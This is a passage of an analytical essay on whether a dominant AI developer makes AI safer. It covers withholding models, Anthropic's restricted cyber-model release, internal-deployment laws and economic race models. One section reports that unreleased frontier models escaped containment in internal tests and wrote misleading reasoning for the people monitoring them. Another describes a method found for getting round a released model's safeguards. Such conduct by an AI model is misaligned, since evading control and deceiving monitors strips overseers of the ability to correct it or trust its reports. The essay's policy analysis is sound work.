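No one can know whether teenagers would have been safer if Google had released LaMDA itself. Google's child safety requirement might have stopped some of the alleged conversations, but a chatbot inside Assistant would have reached far more children. Despite its caution, Google was sued over a product it had declined to make, partly because it had paid so much to get the developers back.

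### What Google did with the time

Google's restraint could have delayed chatbots by at most 34 months, the time between its announcement of Meena and the release of ChatGPT. The real delay was probably shorter, because Meena was much weaker than the chatbots of 2022. It had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the largest LaMDA had 137 billion. Pichai said on the podcast that Google might have released its own chatbot "nine months later". If he meant nine months after ChatGPT, competition brought Bard forward by about five months.

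Google did use some of the time for safety research. *LaMDA* (2022), the technical paper on the chatbot, defines a measure of safety that covers harmful suggestions and unfair bias. To improve the chatbot's score, Google's researchers paid people to label its replies and trained a filter on those labels. LaMDA then produced several replies to each message, and the filter removed the unsafe ones. The researchers found that making the model larger improved its conversation more than its safety, so Google could not rely on size alone to make the chatbot safe. Google published these results, so other developers could learn from them.

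Google was also losing safety researchers during this period. In late 2020 it blocked Gebru and her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper on the risks of large language models, and both were gone by February 2021. That May, Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, but one former employee told Bloomberg they were routinely discouraged from working on fairness, to the point that it affected their performance review.

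Google's most obvious missed opportunity was to train its chatbot on human feedback earlier. OpenAI had been collecting people's ratings of its models' answers for about two years before ChatGPT, while Google, by Pichai's account, still had no complete version of LaMDA trained on such ratings in 2022. Google then employed contract workers to rate Bard's answers in a hurry. One said raters had as little as five minutes to judge a detailed answer on a subject as complex as the origins of the American Civil War. Google could have started that work in 2020, when it had no deadline. Instead, it worked to a timetable set by OpenAI's launch and released Bard while two of its own reviewers thought it was not ready.

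## What withholding a model does for safety

Withholding a model prevents harms that depend on outside access. Google's unreleased chatbot, for example, could not give the public bad advice. But a withheld model can still malfunction on the company's own computers, employees can still misuse it, and thieves can still try to copy it.

### Misuse and time to prepare

A developer can check why fifty organisations want a model, but not why millions of customers do, so restricting access makes deliberate misuse much harder. It also gives other people time to prepare. If a model can find weaknesses in banking software, for example, banks can repair them before criminals get a similar model.

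These benefits last only until somebody else releases an equally capable model. Suppose one developer withholds a model that is good at hacking, and its nearest rival will release a similar one in eight months. Software companies then have eight months to repair their products. If the first developer were two years ahead, the companies could have two years. A dominant developer could therefore do more to limit misuse than one with close rivals, if it chose to wait.

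Anthropic tried this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to large companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

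Six weeks later, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, and they had repaired 75. That number would have risen later, since the usual 90-day period for repairs had not ended. But some of these maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Withholding a model for extra months helps less if nobody has time to make repairs.

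The count of flaws comes from Anthropic, but outsiders checked part of it. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model had rated as serious. They found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. In a June review, Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in discovering them was unclear.

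Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The company added about 150 organisations to the programme, but thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Most of them could benefit only indirectly, when one of the 200 or so partners repaired software they used. Simon Willison, an independent software developer without access, still thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

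### From restricted access to general release

Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement. Anthropic added classifiers to this version, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, or most kinds of biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved cyberdefenders received Mythos 5, the same model without some of the restrictions.

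The timing is hard to interpret. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later, it described its own safeguards as robust enough for a general release. Testers had spent weeks trying to break them, so Anthropic may have been waiting for the results. It may also have been eager to start selling Fable, which cost twice as much as the company's previous best public models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

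Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, so the defenders lost Mythos 5 too. The order did not cover Anthropic's American employees, who could have kept using both models internally.

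The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A government can therefore make even closely matched developers hold back, although Anthropic complained that officials had not followed a fair or transparent procedure. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

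### What outsiders can no longer find out

Public use exposes faults that a company's own testers miss, because customers use a model in ways that nobody planned. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around the model's safeguards and found no method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Within days of the launch, the government had heard of a method that worked on a narrower range. Even if that method was nearly harmless, as Anthropic says, the company still learned something about its safeguards.

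A developer can invite outsiders to examine a model that the public cannot use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview in this way. Later, with only a short time for testing, it made progress towards a general method of defeating Fable's safeguards. But the developer decides whom to invite and how long they have, and it may refuse access altogether, as Google did when its own staff wanted researchers to try LaMDA.

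Withholding can also leave society with less practice dealing with AI. If a company builds four models, each better than the last at impersonating people, and releases all four, banks encounter the weakest first and can improve their identity checks as the models improve. If it releases only the fourth, banks must deal with the whole improvement at once. This argument for gradual release works best when the early failures are small, such as a few fraudulent payments that a bank can recover from. It is weaker when an early failure could cut off a city's electricity, because the city may not recover quickly.

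### Internal use and loss of control

Withholding a model does much less to prevent loss of control. A model can deceive people or resist correction during training or while employees are using it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so the company was exposed to the model's faults well before its partners were.

A company's internal version may also be more dangerous than the version it sells. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that researchers often use "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal model may have permission to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. An employee could deliberately misuse these permissions or give a careless instruction with serious consequences.

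A withheld model's mistakes inside the company can also affect later products. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. If a withheld model introduced a subtle fault into the software that trains its successor, the successor could inherit the problem and eventually reach the public, even if the first model was never released.

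Internal use has some safety advantages. A company can monitor a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers, and it can shut the model down without cutting off a hospital or a bank. It can also use the model to develop safeguards. This last benefit depends on whether the company assigns the model to that work or to building a more capable successor.

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted whether anyone could release them safely. Mills also reported that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes concealed their reasoning or wrote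 a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Reserving models for internal use would keep their hacking skills away from most criminals, but it would not solve the problem that worried many of these employees, which was that models were already escaping control inside the companies. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models, including a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

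Anthropic agreed. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility began in training. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A delay before training can reduce the risk from internal use, but a delay before release comes too late.

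Stopping training would prevent new models from adding to the danger, but would leave the existing ones in use. A company that stopped alone would risk losing its lead, which is one reason some people propose slowing all developers together. A dominant developer could stop for longer before anyone caught up. But it would have to give up faster research as well as sales, and the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

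Mills's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot test the models they described. Some of the sources may have exaggerated the danger or seen only the worst results. The companies' replies did not settle how capable or controllable the models were.

### Why revenue is a poor filter for danger

A firm that withholds products to protect revenue compares a new product's sales with the older sales it would displace. That comparison leaves out harm to other people. For example, the firm would shelve a harmless travel assistant that would bring in $2 billion but reduce its advertising revenue by $3 billion. It would sell a model that is very good at finding software flaws if the model would bring in $5 billion and displace only $1 billion of older sales, even if criminals would use it to do $20 billion of damage. Liability or fear for its reputation may make the firm count some of that damage,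 but usually not all of it.

More dangerous models may even bring in more revenue. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, abilities that businesses pay for. If the same improvements make models both more useful and more dangerous, firms will often be least willing to withhold the models that most need caution.

Preventing harm is the most plausible main reason Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The model threatened no lucrative older business, so protecting revenue does not explain the decision. Keeping a technical advantage explains little, since Anthropic gave access to competitors such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A shortage of computing power may also have made a small release convenient. Even in June, Anthropic planned to remove Fable from its subscriptions after two weeks until it had more capacity.

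One of Fable's safeguards detects requests that seem intended to train a competing model and passes them to the weaker model. Anthropic argues that competitors could otherwise release models with similar abilities but no safeguards. The safeguard also protects Anthropic's lead and sales, so its usefulness to the company is not a measure of how much it improves safety.

A firm may also hold back a safety measure because of its effect on revenue. In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had an unreleased tool for identifying text written by ChatGPT. The tool slightly altered how ChatGPT chose among reasonable next words, leaving a statistical pattern, called a watermark, that a detector could find but readers would not notice. According to the Journal, the tool was 99.9% effective on long enough passages and had been ready for about a year.

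In a 2023 OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to sales for withholding the watermark. People could defeat it by having another model reword the text, and it might stigmatize people who used ChatGPT because English was not their first language. These objections are serious, but a detector that caught only careless cheating would still help teachers.

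Google went ahead with a similar watermark, SynthID. In October 2024 it published a test of SynthID on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot. Users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Google also made the method available to other developers. OpenAI may therefore have worried too much about losing customers, although the test did not measure what people would do if they knew a teacher could detect their use of Gemini.

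Dominance could help safety by making a watermark more practical. A developer whose users had no alternative would lose fewer of them by adding a watermark, and its detector would cover more of the AI text in circulation. But it would have less reason to satisfy teachers and publishers who wanted a watermark, because it could not win their business from a rival.

### Who controls a withheld model

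If a company keeps its most powerful model to itself, its leaders gain an ability that nobody else has. This may reduce misuse by outsiders but increase the damage that insiders could do. The single Western project that Davidson and Hadshar consider is an extreme version of this problem, because it would face even less competition than a dominant company and would probably work closely with the US government.

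The project could keep its best systems to itself and use them to gain money or political influence, while everyone else might have to manage with much weaker AI. Davidson and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties, meaning hidden behaviour that makes a model serve one person or group. Experts at rival companies have the skill and the incentive to expose such wrongdoing, and there would be fewer of them if only one project remained.

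Project Glasswing is a mild example of this power. Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview to protect themselves and made them meet its security requirements. Axios notes that OpenAI gives vetted researchers and partners similar access to its own cyber models. A defender that one company rejects can therefore try the other. With only one developer, a rejected defender would have no comparable alternative.

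Outsiders can still benefit from a model they can't use. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and everyone can read the proof. Some people who want to keep frontier models inside the companies hope to share their benefits through specialised products for science and business. The companies would then decide which problems their best models were used for.

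Security is part of the case for a single project. Withholding a model achieves little if a criminal group or a foreign government steals it. Suppose each of three companies has a 10% chance of having its model stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project with the same defences would face a 10% chance, and it could afford better defences and get more government help.

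Davidson and Hadshar doubt the advantage would be so large. One project holding the most powerful AI in the West would attract more determined attackers, perhaps sooner. If those attackers raised the project's risk of theft from 10% to 30%, merging the three companies would have made theft more likely. A very large project might also have as many employees and buildings to protect as the separate companies had. The government could instead help several companies secure their models, or require them to do it themselves.

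A single project would also remove the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. If pooling computing power put the United States further ahead of China, the project could pause at a dangerous moment without losing its lead. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models. Merging the Western projects could also add bureaucracy and slow innovation, so the lead might not grow.

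Davidson and Hadshar think a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They present this as a rough and very uncertain judgement. It depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims is below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher might accept more concentration of power in return for a longer pause.

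Governments could limit what a leading developer keeps to itself. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals copies of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. Both rules would spread dangerous abilities more widely, weakening the protection from misuse that withholding provides. A sufficiently powerful developer might also ignore them. Competitors are a more durable check because the developer can't remove them with a single decision.

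### What developers must disclose about internal use

California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, covers internal use but keeps most of the details from the public. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out different duties for released and unreleased models. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model when it makes the model available to others. If the developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the report must also summarize the model's catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The reporting duty would probably apply to the restricted release of Mythos Preview, because partners used the model on their own software, but it would not apply to a model that only employees use.

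Large developers must also publish a general plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Secrecy is reasonable if publication would help attackers, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking the companies' conclusions.

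Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, whether or not the model is public, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could therefore discover that an internal model had escaped some of its restrictions and have no duty to report it. The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might deter a firm from inventing a danger to excuse a delay made for commercial reasons.

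New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Kwon and Casper studied the act before its final amendments. They write that it required internal-use summaries like California's but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. They also point out that neither state defined how much internal use counts as "extensive", a term that triggers some duties, or had an independent way to verify what the companies submitted.

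Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that was the first in the United States to require yearly independent third-party audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, says the law also requires periodic summaries of internal-use risks. But the audits do not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue.

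European law is less clear about models that a company never releases. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, describes the European Union's safety requirements as binding on developers that have deployed or will deploy very large models there. Kwon and Casper think the law probably also covers some internal systems, because it includes systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The law exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. Companies must provide detailed reports on models they put on the market, but for internal systems the main document is a general safety plan.

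Congress could set a national standard, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the state laws as inspiration for a possible federal bill. One 2025 bill would have applied its penalties only when a company released a system externally. Kwon and Casper contrast this approach with nuclear regulation, where government inspectors work inside the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. No law they examined gives inspectors comparable access to an AI company's unreleased models.

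## How the number of rivals changes spending on safety in formal models

Laws can make a company assess its unreleased AI models, but the company still decides how much speed to give up for safety. That decision depends partly on how many rivals it has and how close they are. Economists study such decisions using game theory, looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own choice. The economists' models leave out a great deal, and most of the numbers in them are assumed rather than measured.

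### How a lead makes room for safety

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; republished in a journal in 2016). In it, several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

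A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The teams' *enmity*, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so winning would be worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

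*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps the second team from overtaking it. This level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the size of the lead, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but winning that way would be worth just under 0.2 to it, and losing is worth 0.2, half of the leader's safety. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. A lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. This is the clearest formal argument that dominance helps, and it depends on the size of the lead, not on the leader's wealth.

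Adding teams usually shrinks the best team's lead over the second best. If capabilities are random and uniformly distributed, that lead averages μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. With μ at 0.9 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from 0.3 to 0.15 and raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 85%.

Adding teams can instead lower the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks because they expect to be behind, but with more teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. If the teams could all see each other's capabilities, it would be about 10% for two teams and 22% for five. AI companies in 2026 are in between, since they can test each other's public models but not the unreleased ones.

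### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival. The industry's total resources, such as chips and researchers, are fixed.

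When the same total amount of money is divided among more firms, each firm spends a larger fraction of its share on speed. Moving money from safety to speed raises a firm's chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances, while the added danger is shared by all of them. With more firms, AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they race even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off. In an invented example, the winner gains 100 if all goes well, the losers gain nothing, and every firm loses 50 if there is a catastrophe.

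| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Average payoff to each firm when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40 |
| 3 | 20% | 16.7 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 40% | −8 |

Five firms would all be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm dropped out, the other four would keep racing, and it would still face a 30% chance of catastrophe with no chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff would be −15, compared with −8 if it stayed in. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it.

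Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, it makes AGI more dangerous.

A simplified calculation with the same invented figures shows how the effect can reverse. With two firms, one that reached AGI today would have an expected payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. A firm still in the race expects 40 on average but has to wait for it, so it might value its position at 20 and gain 65 by finishing now. If both firms get more chips, the race will end sooner, and the same position might be worth 30. The gain from finishing now then falls to 55, so the firm has less reason to hurry. The value of its position weakens its incentive to finish, just as a monopolist's existing profit weakens its incentive to innovate in the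 replacement effect.

With five firms, a firm that reached AGI today would expect a payoff of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. A firm still in the race expects −8, but might discount this to −4 because the loss is some way off. More chips bring the loss nearer, so the firm might discount it only to −6. The gain from finishing now instead of staying in the race then rises from 44 to 46, so the firm hurries more.

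Monopoly profits are one source of such resources, so this model supports the hope that they pay for safety, but only if the firm has few rivals. With many rivals, the same money would do harm. This applies both to Google's advertising profits and to the billions that investors have put into Anthropic. Even when extra money makes AGI safer, it leaves governments less time to prepare.

Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project could help in some circumstances. They find that a firm can gain by credibly promising to go slowly, because its rivals should slow down in response.

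### Why two rivals might be worse than five

A year earlier, Polborn, one of the same economists, had reached a different conclusion about adding competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a firm's product more powerful and therefore more likely to win. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the firm with the loosest restrictions.

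No firm gains by being more careful than the most reckless one, since that would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All firms therefore end up equally reckless. In Polborn's worked example, the chance of catastrophe with *N* firms is at best

*P* = 1 ÷ [1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) ÷ ((*N* − 1)*dv*)],

where *v* is what winning is worth to the most eager firm, as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and *d* measures how decisive a more powerful product is. If *v* is 0.1 and *d* is 30, the chance is 42% with two firms, 39% with three and 32% with five. If *d* is only 3, it is between 4% and 7% in all three cases.

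Two firms are the worst case for safety because a slightly more powerful product often decides a contest between two firms, but seldom one between five. The harm a firm would suffer in a catastrophe hardly changes with the number of rivals because, as Polborn points out, dying is just as bad however many others die.

This comparison assumes that the most eager firm stays equally eager. In practice, having more entrants probably makes it more likely that one is unusually reckless. If three more firms joined the first two, and one of them valued winning twice as highly, the formula would give 48% instead of 42%.

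Armstrong and colleagues normally expect two well-informed teams to be safer than three, while Polborn's model implies the opposite. A regulator deciding whether to let two of three leading AI companies merge could therefore cite a model for either decision. In Polborn's model, as in most of the others, a single developer is safest because it has no rivals.

### When two firms can agree to wait

Companies can also react to each other during a race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Each firm has a top speed of 1, and safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen only if either firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

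Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the danger from racing is below that figure, they cannot sustain a pause, because either would do better by racing.

When the danger is above (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept going. Between these two limits, racing and restraint can both be equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

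With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances at 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier, because firms give up less speed. Patience also makes restraint easier, because the greatest dangers of a race come late.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their models. If a firm can develop a model internally for a year before its rival finds out, it can build a year's lead while pretending to wait. For some levels of danger between the two limits, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms keep holding back only if rivals would discover hidden development soon enough. A company that withholds its best model for safety may therefore make a mutual pause less likely, unless it lets rivals verify what it has developed.

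Fudenberg and Koh do not model a single firm. But a monopolist has no rival to take customers from, so its gain from extra capability might be closer to α − β than to α. If so, it would still race when the danger was below the lower limit, but it would reliably slow down between the limits, where two firms might not trust each other to do so. On this reading, dominance helps most when the danger is moderate, and not at all when the firm thinks the danger is small.

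### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger may not stop a race, because a firm that waits is still exposed to the catastrophe if its rival goes ahead. Suppose whoever deploys AGI first has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each firm loses 1,000. A firm that deploys expects 80 − 200 = −120. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −200, which is 80 worse.

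If each firm would lose 10,000 in a disaster, deploying is worth −1,920 and waiting −2,000. The difference is still 80, because the disaster lowers both values by the same amount. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows with the possible damage.

This result depends on the rival deploying no matter what the firm does. If the rival would also wait, the firm's expected payoff would be 0 from waiting and −120 from deploying, so it would wait. Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of firms deciding whether to start a race, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI companies can still restrain each other or are already committed to racing.

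A dominant developer has no rival that would deploy if it waited, so waiting avoids the risk of disaster, and in this example it would wait. But it counts only its own losses. If the company would lose 300 in a disaster and everyone else would lose far more, it would still deploy, because its expected gain of 80 minus its expected loss of 60 leaves 20.

Tan suggests two ways to restore caution without a monopoly. A government could make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm, or the firms could agree to share the prize. Liability would have to deter the firm beforehand, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

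### A numerical scenario

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might matter in a hypothetical scenario that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each AI lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, while 5% always goes to safety research.

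| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One common rule for three labs | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model to match. The other rows show the model's results after that adjustment, and none of the figures are forecasts. If the three labs' risk were 25% instead, a common rule would reduce it to 3.8%.

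A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by enough. With *N* labs, the required reduction is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*q*.

Here *r* is how much a lab discounts each month of waiting, κ is how much a month's head start improves its odds of winning, and *q* is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth. For three labs, the formula gives 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the figure is only 0.25%, because the rule slows every lab equally and none loses ground. With one lab, the second term disappears, leaving 0.25%, so a monopolist would choose the same slow pace that the common rule would produce.

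If only one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule would achieve.

Requiring all three labs to put 25% of their computing power into safety would lower the risk only to 54%, because they would also speed up their capability research. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow AI development. The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of their work.

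The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Under the common rule, labs spend 0.06% of their computing power on making models more capable, which no real company would do. Gan's labs care only about what they have at the end, so they lose no sales by offering customers an outdated model for years.

### Safety that customers pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can increase spending on safety. The paper models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may face a penalty or damage to its reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra training to make such mistakes rarer.

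A firm whose model makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from its rivals. This benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole, so firms spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that when four firms sell moderately similar services, each values a reduction in the cost of mistakes at twice its value to the industry as a whole. If doubling the safety training data halves the mistakes, each firm uses about 41% more of this data than would maximize combined profit.

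The provider in Tsoy's model may spend too little on improvements. They help every agency, but the provider has to bargain with each one over fees and recovers only part of the benefit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they can't arrange this through separate bargaining. The model is relevant to a dominant AI developer because the provider has no competitor, although the shortfall comes from the bargaining rather than the lack of competition.

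More competition can reduce the agencies' own spending on safety. As their number grows, each earns less and has less to gain from avoiding mistakes. The provider spends more, because the same improvement now serves more customers.

Competition pushes firms towards whatever wins business. Tsoy's agencies spend heavily on safety because they gain at their rivals' expense by making fewer mistakes, while Gan's labs race because they gain by arriving sooner. Tsoy's model covers only common, limited errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes.

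Customers have good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives correct advice, but much less reason to pay for precautions that protect everyone. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over eight billion people, or 12.5 cents each. If the company has 10 million customers, the precaution is worth $1.25 million to them in total. They would probably pay even less, because each is protected whether or not they contribute.

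*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should produce considerable spending on preventing many types of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. But it maintains that frontier companies neglect research into unlikely catastrophes. The two kinds of safety work overlap, since a model that ignores instructions annoys customers now and could be dangerous later.

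Dominance therefore affects safety for customers and safety for everyone else differently. A company without close rivals can be slower to fix errors that annoy its customers. It is also freer to delay a model to protect people who are not its customers, though its customers will not reward it for doing so.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool of resources, but investors may put more money into an industry with several promising companies than into one with an established winner. If so, a merger would shrink the pool as well as the number of racers. Gan lets every new lab bring its own computing power. In the main version, each lab still races harder as the number of labs grows. In another version, where each lab also adds its own danger, each lab may slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.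 More rivals can therefore mean more danger even when the pool of resources isn't fixed.

The assumption of a single winner matters more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell AI, and the leader in sales to businesses has already changed. If being first is only half as decisive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe with three labs falls from 75% to 49%, a slightly larger drop than from removing one lab. Self-improving AI could make the assumption more realistic.

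Firms could also share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend Armstrong's model by having every firm promise to give away part of any enormous profit. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as reducing enmity. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72 if firms promise half the prize to causes they value almost as highly as their own profit. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join such an agreement when the race is more dangerous, but a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

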